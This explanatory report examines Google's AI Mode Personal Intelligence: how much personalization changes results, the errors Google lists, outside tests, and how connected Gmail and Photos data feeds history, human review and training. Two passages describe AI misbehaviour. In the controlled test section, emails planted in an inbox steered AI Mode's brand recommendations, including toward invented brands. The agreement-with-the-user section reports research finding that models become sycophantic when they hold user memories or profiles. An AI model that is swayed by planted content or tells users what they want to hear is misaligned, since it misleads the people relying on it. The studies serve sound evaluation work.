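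MediaPost's *How Google Brought Intelligence Into Search AI Mode*, a commentary from the week of the launch, argues that "intelligence" is a new name for what used to be called personalization. That fairly describes the aim and much of the data, but it understates the change in method, because no version of Search before AI Mode could read a receipt and a boarding time and write advice based on both.

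Google still uses the older kind of personalization on ordinary results pages. According to a current Google help page, Search may reorder links, or move a block of videos above websites for someone who usually watches videos. A note at the bottom of the results page shows whether the results are personalized, and a "Try without" link shows the other version. On a related page, Google says the two versions sometimes look the same because the effect was too small to move the results.

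### How much personalization researchers measured

Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion about ordinary Search. Hannák and colleagues published the best-known measurement in 2013 and extended it in 2017. They had to separate personalization from everything else that changes results, including index updates, differences between data centers and Google's own experiments.

The researchers recruited 200 people in the US with Google accounts and ran the same 80 searches from each person's browser. Each time, two automated scripts ran the same search at the same moment from new accounts with almost no history, so any difference between the two scripts' results had to be noise. If those results differed in 5 of every 100 positions, for example, and a real person's results differed from them in 17, the remaining 12 would be due to personalization.

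Averaged over all positions, personalization changed 11.7% of Google's results, or a little more than one result on a page of ten. The top results varied least. Searches for companies such as Gap and Home Depot were among the most personalized, along with "greece" and "human rights", while factual questions such as "what is gout" were among the least. Hannák and colleagues examined the most personalized pages by hand and found that most of the differences, such as links to different branches of a store, came from location. On Microsoft's Bing, with 100 participants, personalization changed 15.8% of results.

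A second experiment tested possible causes one at a time. The researchers created accounts that differed in a single respect, such as age, gender, browser or search history, and had each account run 120 searches a day for 30 days. Only login status and the location of the internet connection had a measurable effect. Search history had no measurable effect, which is surprising given how Google described its system.

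The study has limits. The researchers collected their data in late 2012 and early 2013, and an account made for an experiment has much less history than a person's real account. They also had to send the real users' searches over an unencrypted connection, where Google turned off some personalization. They call their result a lower bound.

*You can't see what you can't see* (2019) cites a study by Salehi and colleagues that found a much larger effect, with only 53% of results appearing in both personalized and unpersonalized searches. But the researchers removed personalization by using Startpage, a private search engine, and Tor, which hides where a user is, so some of the difference may come from location. Tests described in *Evaluating Web Search Engines Results for Personalization and User Tracking* (2022) also suggest this. Results changed little when people signed in or switched personalization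 on, but changed significantly when a search that had returned Australian results went through Tor.

Recent studies of Google's AI answers mostly address questions other than personalization. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) ran 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025 and found no significant differences between locations. Its researchers stayed logged out to exclude personalization. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers when the summaries appear, which sources they use and how faithful they are to those sources. Neither study shows how much an answer in AI Mode changes when a user connects Gmail.

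### Do tailored answers narrow what people see?

The writer Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" for the worry that personalization hides things from people without their knowledge. In his best-known example, which Hannák and colleagues retell, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian revolution got news of the protests, while others got links to travel agencies. The argument is that a search engine learns what a person tends to click and shows more of it, which leads to more clicks of the same kind. The person can't object to what is missing because they don't know that other people see something else.

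The measurements of ordinary Search are evidence against a strong version of this claim. Most results, especially the top ones, were the same for everyone, and much of the variation came from people's locations rather than their beliefs. A weaker version could still be true, because the 11.7% figure is an average and the effect could be larger for particular searches. Two of the most personalized queries were political.

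That evidence applies poorly to written answers because it concerns lists, where a page that drops from second place to fifth is still visible. In a 2011 post, Singhal wrote that Google almost always gave people several results to choose from because its best guess was sometimes wrong. A written answer can include several options and links, but readers can't scroll down to find what the model left out. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of searches made in March 2025, found that users who got an AI Overview were significantly less likely to click a result and more likely to end their session.

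*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence on how personal facts affect written answers. In 3,000 runs, Hagar asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results, so only the model's choices could vary. Some runs included a one-line "memory" about the user, such as "The user likes to read" followed by the name of a publisher, and Hagar compared their answers with those from runs without it.

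Naming a publisher raised its chance of being among the first three sources cited by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user was a Republican moved the cited sources politically to the right, by about one source in every five answers. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity did the same, and it also raised the share of answers citing an article with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share rose from 24% to 54%, while the OpenAI models never cited such an article. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the content of the memory mattered.

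Personalization is also more likely to exclude sources when an answer cites few of them. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, so a preferred publisher mostly moved up the order. The OpenAI models cited about three, and a preferred publisher often replaced another source. With GPT-6 Luna, for example, the share of answers citing a right-leaning publisher rose from 8% to 58% when the memory named that publisher.

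Hagar did not test Gemini or AI Mode, and Google may handle personal details differently. Google could draw the same inference about what a person likes to read from a mailbox full of one newspaper's newsletters, but it may not pass that inference to the model when the question is about an election. Hagar's experiment shows that models can respond strongly to a small personal detail even when the search results stay fixed. The 2013 measurements don't rule out the same effect in AI Mode.

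How much narrowing matters also depends on the question. Someone flying to Chicago loses nothing when AI Mode leaves out coats made for tropical weather. The sneaker example in Google's launch announcement is less clear, because the style was new to the buyer but from a familiar brand. For news or politics, the user may need the sources that personalization based on their history would rank last.

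### Answers tailored to recent searches

In May 2025, Google promised personalization based on past searches as well as Gmail. It announced a broader use of past searches on November 23, 2026, when it began tailoring AI Overviews and AI Mode to what Newsroom America calls "recent search context". Until then, Google had announced such tailoring only for restaurants.

Ordinary Search has also used earlier searches to personalize results. In 2012, Hannák and colleagues searched for "hawaii" and then "urban outfitters" from Boston, and Google included the clothing chain's stores in Hawaii. In repeated tests with other pairs of words, an earlier search changed about three of the ten results for the next one, but only if the two were less than ten minutes apart. Google has not said how far back "recent" now goes. Planning a trip, which is Google's example, usually takes more than ten minutes, so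 the new period is presumably longer.

The change very probably applies to people who have connected no apps. Google described it separately from the Wallet and Drive connections, which users must opt in to, and did not mention an opt-in for it. This would also fit the earlier case of the user who saw AI Mode check for personalized information without having connected Gmail or Photos. Google has not explicitly confirmed this, though, or said whether the change covers people who are signed out or who live in European countries where Personal Intelligence is unavailable.

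People can turn personalization off in Search settings, but their earlier searches may still have some effect. On its help pages, Google counts recent searches as context and says it uses a person's "current searches" even when personalization is off. Google hasn't explained how it distinguishes current searches from the newly tailored "recent search context".

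## How often does it get a person wrong, and can the user correct it?

Nobody outside Google can say how often Personal Intelligence gets a person wrong, because Google has published no error rates for AI Mode or the Gemini app. It has listed eight kinds of error, with examples. The other evidence is a few reviewers' tests, one controlled experiment on AI Mode and several academic studies of other AI assistants. Users can correct a mistake they notice, but Google acknowledges that the system sometimes misses the correction.

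### The errors Google lists

The list appears in Venkatachary's paper, which mainly describes the Gemini app. In its launch announcement for AI Mode, Google gave a shorter warning that the system might connect unrelated topics or not fully understand the context. If the two products share an engine, most of the list should apply to both.

Personal Intelligence can make mistakes when it searches for data, draws a conclusion from what it finds, or decides whether to use a fact. Google doesn't sort the errors this way, so the last column of the table is an inference from Google's examples.

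| Error | Google's example | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete information | A summary of last month covers only a fraction of the user's activities | Retrieval |
| Missed life changes | The model suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Retrieval |
| Purchases assumed to have been kept | The model recommends the next book in a series after the user returned the first | Retrieval or inference |
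| Another person's tastes | Concert tickets bought for a brother make the user look like a heavy metal fan | Inference |
| Misread relationships | The model takes a mother for a grandmother | Inference |
| Confused dates | The model treats an upcoming deadline as past | Inference |
| Over-personalization | A trip to Australia revolves around coffee shops | Decision to use a fact |
| Forgotten corrections | The model suggests a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak | Retrieval or decision to use a fact |

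A better search could fill in an incomplete summary, but it might not help with life changes, because the user's apps may hold no record of them. Someone who has separated from a partner may have ten years of anniversary bookings in Gmail and no email that mentions the separation, so even a search that works as intended could return outdated evidence.

Returned purchases are difficult for a related reason. Venkatachary writes that the model often treats a transaction record as a completed action. A receipt and a return notice are usually separate emails, and the notice might identify the book only by an order number, so a search for books could find the receipt and miss the return. If the system finds both emails and still recommends the next book, the error is in the inference.

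The receipt for the concert tickets is accurate and the system reads it correctly, but buying something doesn't prove that the buyer likes it. Shared accounts cause a similar problem, as in Google's example of a household that uses one YouTube account. Google had not announced a YouTube connection for AI Mode by late November, but a Gmail address that receives a whole family's orders could cause the same confusion.

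Google attributes the mistakes about relatives to ambiguous text. If a woman writes to her children that "Grandma" is coming to dinner, for example, she may mean her own mother. Dates can be ambiguous too. An email may give a deadline as "next Friday", which the model has to work out from the date of the email and then compare with today's date. If it gets the date wrong, a user might think that a graduate program has closed its applications and not apply.

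Over-personalization can happen even when every fact is right. The user in Google's example does like coffee shops, but asked for a trip to Australia. Venkatachary calls this "tunnel vision" and gives two more examples. After finding an email about the user's job, the model may keep returning to the fact that they are a software engineer. If asked which socks to buy, it may consider only running socks because the user has a marathon coming up. This is hard to prevent because a runner might well want running socks, and the model would have to know what the user had in mind.

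When the system fails to retain a correction, the user's prompt was often ambiguous, according to Venkatachary. "I don't usually eat steak" allows for exceptions and doesn't ask the system to remember anything. Google recommends "Remember that I don't eat meat", which rules out exceptions more clearly and asks the system to remember. For a correction to work a week later, the system has to save it, find it again and give it more weight than old steakhouse receipts.

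### Reviewers' tests of AI Mode

Glenn Gabe, who advises companies on search, published one of the more detailed hands-on accounts soon after the launch. Gabe, in *The Power of Personal Intelligence in Gemini and AI Mode*, describes four requests to AI Mode:

- Keyboard recommendations based on Gabe's history came with reasons that referred to that history.
- Suggestions for football jerseys matched the teams Gabe follows.
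- A plan for a day in Princeton included Palmer Square, college sports and dinner at one of Gabe's favorite restaurants.
- A request for LED signs similar to the last one Gabe bought returned suitable signs, along with Gabe's own photo of the earlier purchase.

Gabe considered all four answers good, but four answers are too few to estimate the error rate well. If AI Mode got one tailored answer in four wrong, it would still get four in a row right about 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The requests also called for personalization, so they didn't test whether AI Mode uses personal facts where they don't belong.

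Search Engine Roundtable tried a more ordinary query, "best baseball team", on an account with neither Gmail nor Photos connected. AI Mode checked for personal information and offered a version without personalization. The two answers opened with almost the same paragraph, but one ranked the teams in a table and the other in paragraphs. The personalized answer also added some historical background. Personalization made little difference here, but the system had no emails or photos to draw on.

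### A controlled test with invented brands

The strongest evidence about AI Mode comes from iPullRank, a search marketing agency. In *Your Inbox Might Be the Next AI Search Signal*, Sussman (2026) reports testing with two colleagues whether emails and photos could change which brands AI Mode recommends. They used a new Google account with Personal Intelligence, a new one without it as a control, and Sussman's own account with years of history.

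The team placed short emails recommending particular brands in the connected account and added pictures of other brands to Google Photos. They then asked for recommendations in eight categories, including running shoes, banks and coffee machines, using six types of question for each. They collected 1,922 answers between March 30 and April 15, 2026.

In the connected account, the share of answers that included the planted brands rose from 23.9% to 66.8%. In the control account, it fell from 21.9% to 18.9%. Subtracting the change in the control account removes shifts that affected AI Mode in general:

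(66.8 − 23.9) − (18.9 − 21.9) = 42.9 + 3.0 = 45.9 percentage points

Some of the emails recommended invented brands, such as a running shoe called Velstride and a bank called HarborTrust. These brands appeared in 35.7% of the relevant answers, without a web source because none existed.

An email recommending a product shows only that somebody recommended it, not that the user likes it or even that it exists. A user might welcome a reminder of a friend's suggestion, but only if the answer makes clear where it came from. Sussman counted every appearance of a brand, including any in answers that explained the source, so the 35.7% is not an error rate. It does show that AI Mode did not reliably check a brand against the web before including it.

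The effect was probably larger in the test than it would be for most people. The connected account was new, so the planted emails had little competition from other messages, and those emails were all recent and made explicit recommendations. Sussman found that brands often gained more from the planted emails than from the history that had built up naturally in the older account. Search Engine Journal's *Gmail Content Shows Brand Visibility Boost In AI Mode* also notes that the test covered only three accounts and 17 days. Google has changed AI Mode's default model twice since then.

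The effect was often strongest when the team asked for exactly three recommendations and less consistent when they asked what was "best right now". Recommendations for banks and marketing agencies were harder to influence than those for hoodies or coffee machines.

It is unclear whether unopened emails influence AI Mode's results. Near Media's *How Google’s Personal Intelligence is Quietly Revolutionizing (Everyone's) Search Results*, an interview with Sussman, lists their influence among its main points. But Sussman's written report lists opened and unopened emails among the things still to test. If unopened emails do influence results, AI Mode could wrongly treat a newsletter the user always ignores as evidence of their taste.

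### Reviewers' tests of the Gemini app

Tests of the Gemini app are less direct evidence about Search, but they cover more ordinary questions. In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, Amanda Caswell asked the app for a chicken recipe. The reply included a note that she would be at a book fair in September to promote her book and would therefore want to save time. She says this kind of thing happened nearly every time, and that the answers became more focused once she turned the feature off.

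According to Fortune (2026), Google said the app would use Personal Intelligence only when Gemini determined that it would help. But Caswell's experience suggests that, at least for her account, the app used it too readily.

Gabe's tests of the Gemini app went much better. The app correctly identified a seat at Yankee Stadium, a restaurant from a few years earlier and what Gabe had bought on a visit to Penn State. It also found golf videos by instructors Gabe had watched before. Gabe was asking about personal history or tastes, whereas Caswell had asked for a recipe. The two accounts are compatible if the app is good at finding personal facts on request and worse at leaving them out otherwise. Johnson also reached a mixed verdict in *Gemini with Personal Intelligence is awfully familiar*, a review for The Verge, finding that the chatbot knew its user better but was "plagued by the same old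 problems".

Caswell attributes the intrusions to her earlier chats with Gemini. Google plans to connect those chats to AI Mode, which could cause the same problem in Search unless AI Mode is more selective about what it uses.

### What researchers have measured in other assistants

Researchers have measured similar failures in AI assistants that store facts about their users. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for over-personalization with 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. Human reviewers checked each question. The researchers tested six models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without memory and with four memory systems.

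The simplest memory system searched past conversations and gave the model the passages it found. More elaborate systems, such as MemU, also summarized the conversations or built a picture of the user. Just over half of the questions tested whether a model gave varied answers. The researchers measured this by how similar the answers were to one another. An AI scorer rated the answers to the other questions. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 100 is the best possible score.

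| What the test measured | No memory | Simple search | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving personal facts out of an unrelated answer | 99.6 | 69.0 | 25.7 |
| Leaving them out when the topic only seems related | 95.2 | 40.2 | 22.4 |
| Resisting a false factual claim | 88.6 | 61.6 | 55.8 |
| Giving varied answers to related questions | 63.5 | 52.8 | 46.3 |

A model without memory has almost no personal facts to misuse, so its high scores in the first two rows are unsurprising. The third row is more worrying because the model accepted the same false claims more readily when it had memories of the user. Across all six models, adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

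Hu and colleagues found two causes. First, the memory systems returned stored facts even when none were relevant to the question. A search that ranks items by similarity always returns a top result, however poor the match, unless its designers set a minimum score. Second, the models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention measures how strongly each part of the input influences the text the model is producing.

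A minimum similarity score would help with unrelated facts but not with misleading ones. When a question only seemed to concern the user's interests, the memories MemU retrieved still averaged about 80% similarity to it. Google's marathon example has the same problem, because running and socks are related.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a system called MEMOS was better than simple search at answering questions about past conversations, scoring 78 compared with 49. But it was worse at leaving personal facts out of unrelated answers, scoring 43 compared with 78. Filtering or compressing the memories only partly reduced over-personalization, and often made the useful personalization worse.

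These scores can't serve as estimates for AI Mode. The memories came from conversations rather than receipts and photos, the memory systems were not Google's, and AI Mode now uses a much newer model than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google also says it tries to separate general questions from personal ones, at least in the Gemini app. AI Mode probably faces the same difficulty, though, because it also has to decide whether a fact that matches the question belongs in the answer.

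Some evidence suggests that developers can improve that choice. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, also found that irrelevant memories interfere with a model's understanding of what the user wants. Their remedy, which has the model reason about the user's intention and use only the memories that fit it, resolved 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant. Because that sample contained only known failures, it can't show how many good answers the change might spoil, or whether mistakes would fall by 80% overall. Still, the result suggests that Google could reduce over-personalization without giving the model less data.

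#### Agreement with the user

A model that knows what a person believes may tell them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to examine how context changed models' answers. Profiles summarizing what a model had learned about the user were associated with the largest increases in overly agreeable answers, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models reflected a person's viewpoint more only when they could accurately infer it.

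Summarizing may be part of the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested AI assistants with simulated users who express a misconception during a conversation. It compared models that could see the chat history with models that relied on one of three memory systems. Across five models, the memory systems made sycophancy worse, and the step that extracts memories from the conversation contributed substantially. This may be because a short note can keep the user's belief but leave out the discussion that cast doubt on it.

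Google's context packing also condenses personal material before the model uses it, so AI Mode could have a similar weakness. The risk is probably smaller when the user asks about a coat than when they ask a medical or political question. Purchases and bookings reveal opinions less directly than conversations do, and AI Mode can also check its answer against web pages. But it could still infer from an inbox full of orders for a dietary supplement that the user believes the supplement works. None of these studies shows whether AI Mode would then describe the evidence for the supplement more favorably.

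### Correcting a mistake

If a recommendation in AI Mode seems wrong, Google's main remedy is for the user to say so in a follow-up message and explain what they were looking for. In November 2026, Google gave the example "I'm no longer a vegetarian", according to Newsroom America. Such a message should fix the current answer, because the correction is now part of the conversation.

The correction may not last. In Google's example, the user replies in the same thread, and Google has not said whether AI Mode will apply the change in a new one. The user's Gmail also still contains years of bookings at vegetarian restaurants, which a later search could find again. In Google's steakhouse example, a correction fails after a week.

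Users can also give an answer a thumbs-down. Google presents this as feedback for improving the product, not as a way to change what the system has inferred about one person. A thumbs-down also doesn't identify the fault, since it could mean that AI Mode used the wrong city or that the user disliked the coats.

To make a useful correction, the user needs to know which fact caused the mistake. The Gmail and Google Photos icons in AI Mode's answers can help. Gabe could click them to see where the information came from and then open the original item, such as the photo of the LED sign.

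According to Schwartz, the "Personalization" icon that Google promised in November will show the context behind each tailored answer. Google has not said whether the icon will list inferences about the user or only the emails, photos and searches behind them. In the concert example, a link to the ticket receipt would show the user a purchase they remember making, and they might not see a problem, but a line reading "You like heavy metal" would expose the mistaken inference.

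Users can retry an answer without personalization, and they can now also avoid personalization from the start. Google's *Temporary threads are now available in AI Mode in Search* (2026), published on November 17, introduced temporary threads, which aren't personalized and stay out of the user's history. They suit someone buying a gift or researching a topic for a friend, since they should also keep those searches from influencing later answers.

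### Can a user notice what is missing?

These tools work best when the user can see the mistake in the answer. Omissions are harder to notice because they leave no trace. Caswell could see the book fair in her recipe, but she says she didn't realize how bad the answers were until she compared them with those from her work account, which didn't use Personal Intelligence.

Suppose a user took 12 trips last year and asks AI Mode to list them, but it finds only nine. Each trip listed has a Gmail icon that leads to a real booking. The Personalization icon would show the nine emails AI Mode used, but not the three it missed. A user who remembers all 12 trips would notice the omission, but would also have less reason to ask for the list. Anyone who needs a complete list, such as for a tax return, would have to search Gmail directly and compare the results.

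A missing product is harder still to detect. AI Mode might leave out the best coat because the user has never bought that brand. Asking again without personalization could bring the coat back, but answers also vary by chance. In Sussman's control account, which had no personalization, the tested brands appeared in only about one answer in five, so comparing two answers can't show why a brand is missing. The user would need to repeat the question many times with and without personalization, as Sussman's team did.

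Google's precautions can also cause omissions. Venkatachary writes that the model is meant to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, although it will discuss them if asked. This protects people from unwelcome references to an illness, but it could also mean that restaurant suggestions don't account for a food allergy mentioned in the user's email. Someone with an allergy is therefore safer stating it in the question, even if AI Mode has access to every message about it.

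## What happens to the emails and photos a user connects?

When someone connects Gmail to Search, the emails stay in Gmail, and AI Mode looks up a few of them when a question requires it. But details from those emails may end up in the answer, in the user's saved history, and sometimes in material that Google's reviewers read or that Google uses to train its models. Some of these details can remain there after the user disconnects Gmail and deletes the email.

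### One hotel email, step by step

Suppose a hotel in Chicago emails Maria a booking confirmation. The email includes her dates, March 12 to 15, and the name of the sister sharing her room. It also confirms a room near the elevator because Maria is recovering from knee surgery. Maria has connected Gmail to AI Mode, and she asks it for restaurants near her hotel.

AI Mode first has to find the confirmation email, and the Gemini model then has to process the text to use it. The encryption that Venkatachary describes protects the email from someone who steals a disk or taps a cable, but it can't hide the contents from the model.

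The system then condenses the email, perhaps to "Chicago hotel, March 12 to 15, two adults". The summary might leave out the surgery, or include it because Maria may not want to walk far to dinner. The summary might also be the complete email, since a hotel confirmation is often short and highly relevant to such a question.

Google saves AI Mode's answer if Maria's history setting is on. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* lists what the saved history can include, such as searches, AI Mode's answers and data from connected apps. Google doesn't specify there whether "data" means the summary, the complete email or something in between. Even if Google saved only the answer, that answer could contain the hotel's name and the dates.

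Google may then use the interaction for human review, training, or both. It selects only a subset for review, so a reviewer may never see Maria's question. Google doesn't say how large that subset is, and it describes no way for Maria to find out whether her question was in it.

### What "doesn't train directly" means

When Google launched the feature in January, it wrote that AI Mode "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". It said it trains on limited information, such as users' prompts and the model's responses. Google used nearly the same words in March, when it made the feature free in the US.

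In an April version of its help page, Google says that it trains its generative models on the summaries, excerpts, generated media and inferences that help answer a prompt. It also uses information about how the models produced their answers. Because the summary of a short email may be the email itself, Google can train on the full text of some emails.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Google doesn't train on the whole inbox, and it introduced its two examples with "like", implying there are others. But someone who read only the announcement could reasonably conclude that Google never trains on the text of their emails, which would be wrong for some emails. Google had the longer list at the time, at least for its chatbot, since Venkatachary wrote the same month that the Gemini app's training data included summaries, excerpts and inferences.

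How much of a mailbox this involves depends on how often a person asks personal questions. Suppose that someone with 40,000 emails asks AI Mode ten personal questions a week and each answer draws on five emails:

10 × 5 × 52 = 2,600 emails a year

That is at most 6.5% of the mailbox, and less if AI Mode uses the same emails repeatedly. So "not your inbox" fairly describes the quantity. However, AI Mode picks the emails that reveal the most about what the user asked, such as where they are staying or what they buy.

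Google has a practical reason to train on this material. Many of the errors it lists, such as treating a returned book as one the user kept, arise when a model combines a question with personal records. The prompt and response may not show the cause. If developers also have the summary, they can see that the model had the receipt but not the return notice, and can train it to handle such cases better.

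Such training is meant to teach the model how to use a hotel booking without teaching it where Maria stayed, but language models sometimes memorize passages from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. GPT-2 had learned from public web pages, and developers have since worked to reduce memorization, so the result doesn't establish how likely Gemini is to repeat something from a private email. It does show why it matters whether Google removes personal details before training.

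Google says it disconnects the data from the user's account and uses filters designed to remove a broad range of identifying or sensitive information. It makes an exception for material it needs to address abuse or harm. Google doesn't say how often the filters miss something. A name or phone number has a recognizable form, but it would be harder for a filter to determine whether "recovering from knee surgery, sharing with her sister, March 12 to 15" could identify someone.

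#### Changes since April

The rule on training was still on the help page on November 1, according to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy*. The main change was in human review. In April, Google said that reviewers see a subset of the connected data that AI Mode processes. By November, the subset also included data processed by Ask Maps, a conversational feature in Google Maps that can connect to Gmail in some countries.

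TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026) notes that Google may now use the same summaries, excerpts and inferences for ads.

Google Wallet began connecting to AI Mode three weeks after that check. The April wording rules out direct training on Drive, Calendar and other Workspace apps, so it already covered some of the apps Google planned to add. It does not mention Wallet, which isn't part of Workspace. Google may well apply the same rule to Wallet, but someone who keeps bank details there has reason to look for an explicit statement before connecting it.

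### What human reviewers can see

The reviewers include trained workers at companies that Google hires. They check whether answers were inaccurate, harmful or low-quality and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. For Maria's question, a reviewer might see her prompt, the summary of the hotel email, the restaurants AI Mode suggested and information about how the model produced the answer. The reviewer needs some of this personal context, such as which hotel it is, to judge whether a restaurant is nearby.

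Before hired reviewers see an interaction, Google disconnects it from the user's account and reduces the personal information in it, again with an exception for abuse or harm. Google still advises people not to connect an app that contains confidential information they wouldn't want seen by a reviewer or used for training. This warning is especially relevant to doctors, lawyers and journalists who use a personal Gmail account for some of their work, because Google's filters may remove a client's name and still leave enough for a reviewer to recognize the case.

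Photos get more protection than emails. Reviewers don't view pictures from a connected library unless the user submits feedback or Google is dealing with abuse or harm. But they can see summaries and inferences based on the pictures, such as a note that a family often goes skiing.

A photo library still loses some of the privacy it has inside Google Photos when a user connects it to Search. Ask Photos, an AI feature in Google Photos, answers questions about a person's pictures. Google promises in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that humans don't review Ask Photos' responses, apart from feedback and rare cases of abuse or harm, and that it doesn't use personal data in Photos to train generative models outside the app. Once the library is connected, Search's policies apply to the data Search takes from it. Google may train on summaries and inferences based on the pictures, but not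 on the pictures themselves. Asking "Where did we eat in Rome?" could therefore have different privacy consequences in Google Photos and in AI Mode, even if both use the same photos.

### What one connection covers

Maria connected Gmail to get better answers in AI Mode, but her permission covers every Search service, including Shopping and Translate. The switches for connected content let her choose which apps Google can read from, such as Google Photos, but not which Search services can read that content. In the steps that Google and reviewers describe, she can't let AI Mode see her hotel booking without also letting Shopping see it.

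Translate has permission to read her mail, though that doesn't mean it does. A broad permission lets Google add uses later without asking for a new connection. Ask Maps may be an early example. Google's list of Search services already included Maps in April, and by November Google was describing how reviewers handle connected data from Ask Maps. It isn't clear whether people who had already connected Gmail had to approve that use separately.

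Several other settings affect what happens to the data. Google has since replaced two of the settings it required at launch, Web & App Activity and Search personalization, with new ones for Search services. Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026) first covered the change on May 27. Google introduced the new settings gradually, so some people may still have had the old ones months later.

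| Current setting | Earlier name | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Search Services History | Part of Web & App Activity | Whether Google saves searches, AI answers and data from connected apps |
| Personalized Recommendations | Search personalization | Whether Search uses account details and past activity to tailor results |
| Connected Apps | Connected Content Apps | Which apps, such as Gmail, Search can read |
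| Smart features in other Google products | No change announced | Whether products outside Workspace can use Gmail data |

Google carried people's old choices over to the new settings, according to its *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. If someone had turned on Web & App Activity but not personalization, for example, Google turned on only the history setting. Everyone who used Personal Intelligence before the change must have had both old settings on, so Google would have turned on both new ones for them. The history setting may also save media, such as uploaded images and voice search recordings, if the user has ticked "Save media".

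Splitting the settings could let users connect Gmail for tailored answers while keeping Search Services History off. With history off, Google doesn't save new activity to the account or use it for training, unless the user gives feedback. This combination was impossible under the old rules because Personal Intelligence required the setting that saved searches. Google warns that some features that rely on past activity may be unavailable when history is off, but doesn't specify whether Personal Intelligence is one of them. A user can test this by turning history off and asking AI Mode about an upcoming trip.

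Even with history off, a user who gives an answer a thumbs-down may allow Google to use that interaction for training. The user can avoid this by correcting the mistake in a follow-up message instead of submitting feedback.

People who connect nothing can still share private material with AI Mode. If Maria uploads a screenshot of her hotel email, Google may use it to improve its services and show it to reviewers, depending on her settings. Unlike someone who connects their email account, she chooses which email to share and can crop out the line about her knee.

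### Disconnecting an app doesn't delete what Google saved

Suppose Maria decides after her trip that she no longer wants Google to use her email this way. If she disconnects Gmail, Search can't look up any more emails, but her saved history remains. According to Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, Google warns users about this when they disconnect an app, and can keep using the data it has already collected. Deleting the hotel email from Gmail might not help either, because data in Search Services History may outlast the original email or photo, as Sood notes.

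Gmail and Search Services History keep separate records, so deleting one has no effect on the other. Gmail holds the email, while Search Services History holds Maria's conversation with AI Mode and whatever Google saved from the email to answer her.

She therefore has to do two things. To stop new lookups, she can follow the steps that Shah gives:

1. Open the Google Account page and select "Data & privacy".
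2. Select "Personalization settings", then "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services".
3. Open "Connected Apps" and disconnect Google Workspace and Google Photos.

To delete what Google has saved, she goes to My Google Activity and opens Search Services History. She can remove individual items, or select "Turn off and delete activity" to stop saving history and erase what is already there. If she selects only "Turn off", the old history stays and Google can continue to use it. She can also have her history deleted automatically after a chosen period. Before deleting anything, she can download her history with Google Takeout, a tool for exporting data from a Google account. The download may show her what Google kept from her emails.

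Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* states that turning off Personalized Recommendations neither turns off nor deletes Search Services History. If Maria also uses the Gemini app, she has to disconnect Gmail there separately, because the app has its own connections.

Even after both steps, some details of the booking could remain.

| Where details of the booking may be | What Maria can do about them |
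|---|---|
| Gmail | Delete the email |
| Search Services History | Delete the entry or let it expire |
| Material selected for human review | Probably nothing, once Google has disconnected it from her account |
| Training data | Probably nothing; Google keeps it for up to four years |
| A model trained on that data | Nothing that Google describes |

Google's four-year limit applies to data it has disconnected from the account. If Google selected Maria's question for training in March 2026, a version of it could remain until about March 2030, even if she deleted her history the day after her trip. Disconnecting the data protects her because someone looking at the training set shouldn't see her account name next to her question. It also makes deletion harder, since Google would need a way to recognize which entries were hers.

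A user who keeps history off or never connects Gmail avoids adding to the training data, but deleting later can limit only what happens from then on.

### Health and other sensitive facts

Some of the facts AI Mode finds are sensitive, such as Maria's knee surgery. According to Venkatachary, the model is meant not to make assumptions about such facts unprompted. If Maria asks only for restaurants, AI Mode shouldn't mention that she might want a short walk because of her knee, but it can use the information about her surgery if she asks which restaurants suit someone recovering from an operation.

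This limit applies only to the model's answers. AI Mode has to process the hotel email before it can tell that the email mentions surgery, and Google doesn't describe any way to keep health-related emails out of the search. The email could therefore enter her history or reach a reviewer even if the answer never mentions her knee. Google has separate filters that are supposed to remove sensitive information before review and training.

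It is also unclear where Google draws the line, because Venkatachary names health as an example of a sensitive topic but gives no full list. Some facts become sensitive only in combination. For example, a pharmacy receipt, a calendar entry for a clinic and a search for baby names might together suggest a pregnancy. A model that is good at connecting details across apps is also good at making such inferences, so the limit on sensitive topics becomes more important as Google adds more apps.

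The word "aims" suggests that Google expects the model to fail sometimes, but Venkatachary doesn't say how often. A failure could matter a lot on a shared screen. For example, someone planning a family vacation on a living room computer may not want AI Mode to explain that it chose a hotel near a particular hospital.

### People who never agreed

When Maria connects Gmail, AI Mode can also search emails from or about people who didn't connect anything, such as her sister. The sister's name is in the hotel email because Maria put it on the booking, and Maria's inbox may contain years of messages the sister wrote about her job, her children or her divorce. If one of these messages is relevant, it can pass through the same steps as the hotel email.

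Google generally treats received messages as part of the recipient's account. Its September 2024 privacy policy lists content that users receive from others, such as email, among the information Google collects. For Personal Intelligence, Google likewise asks the account holder for consent, and the account holder decides for everyone who has written to that address.

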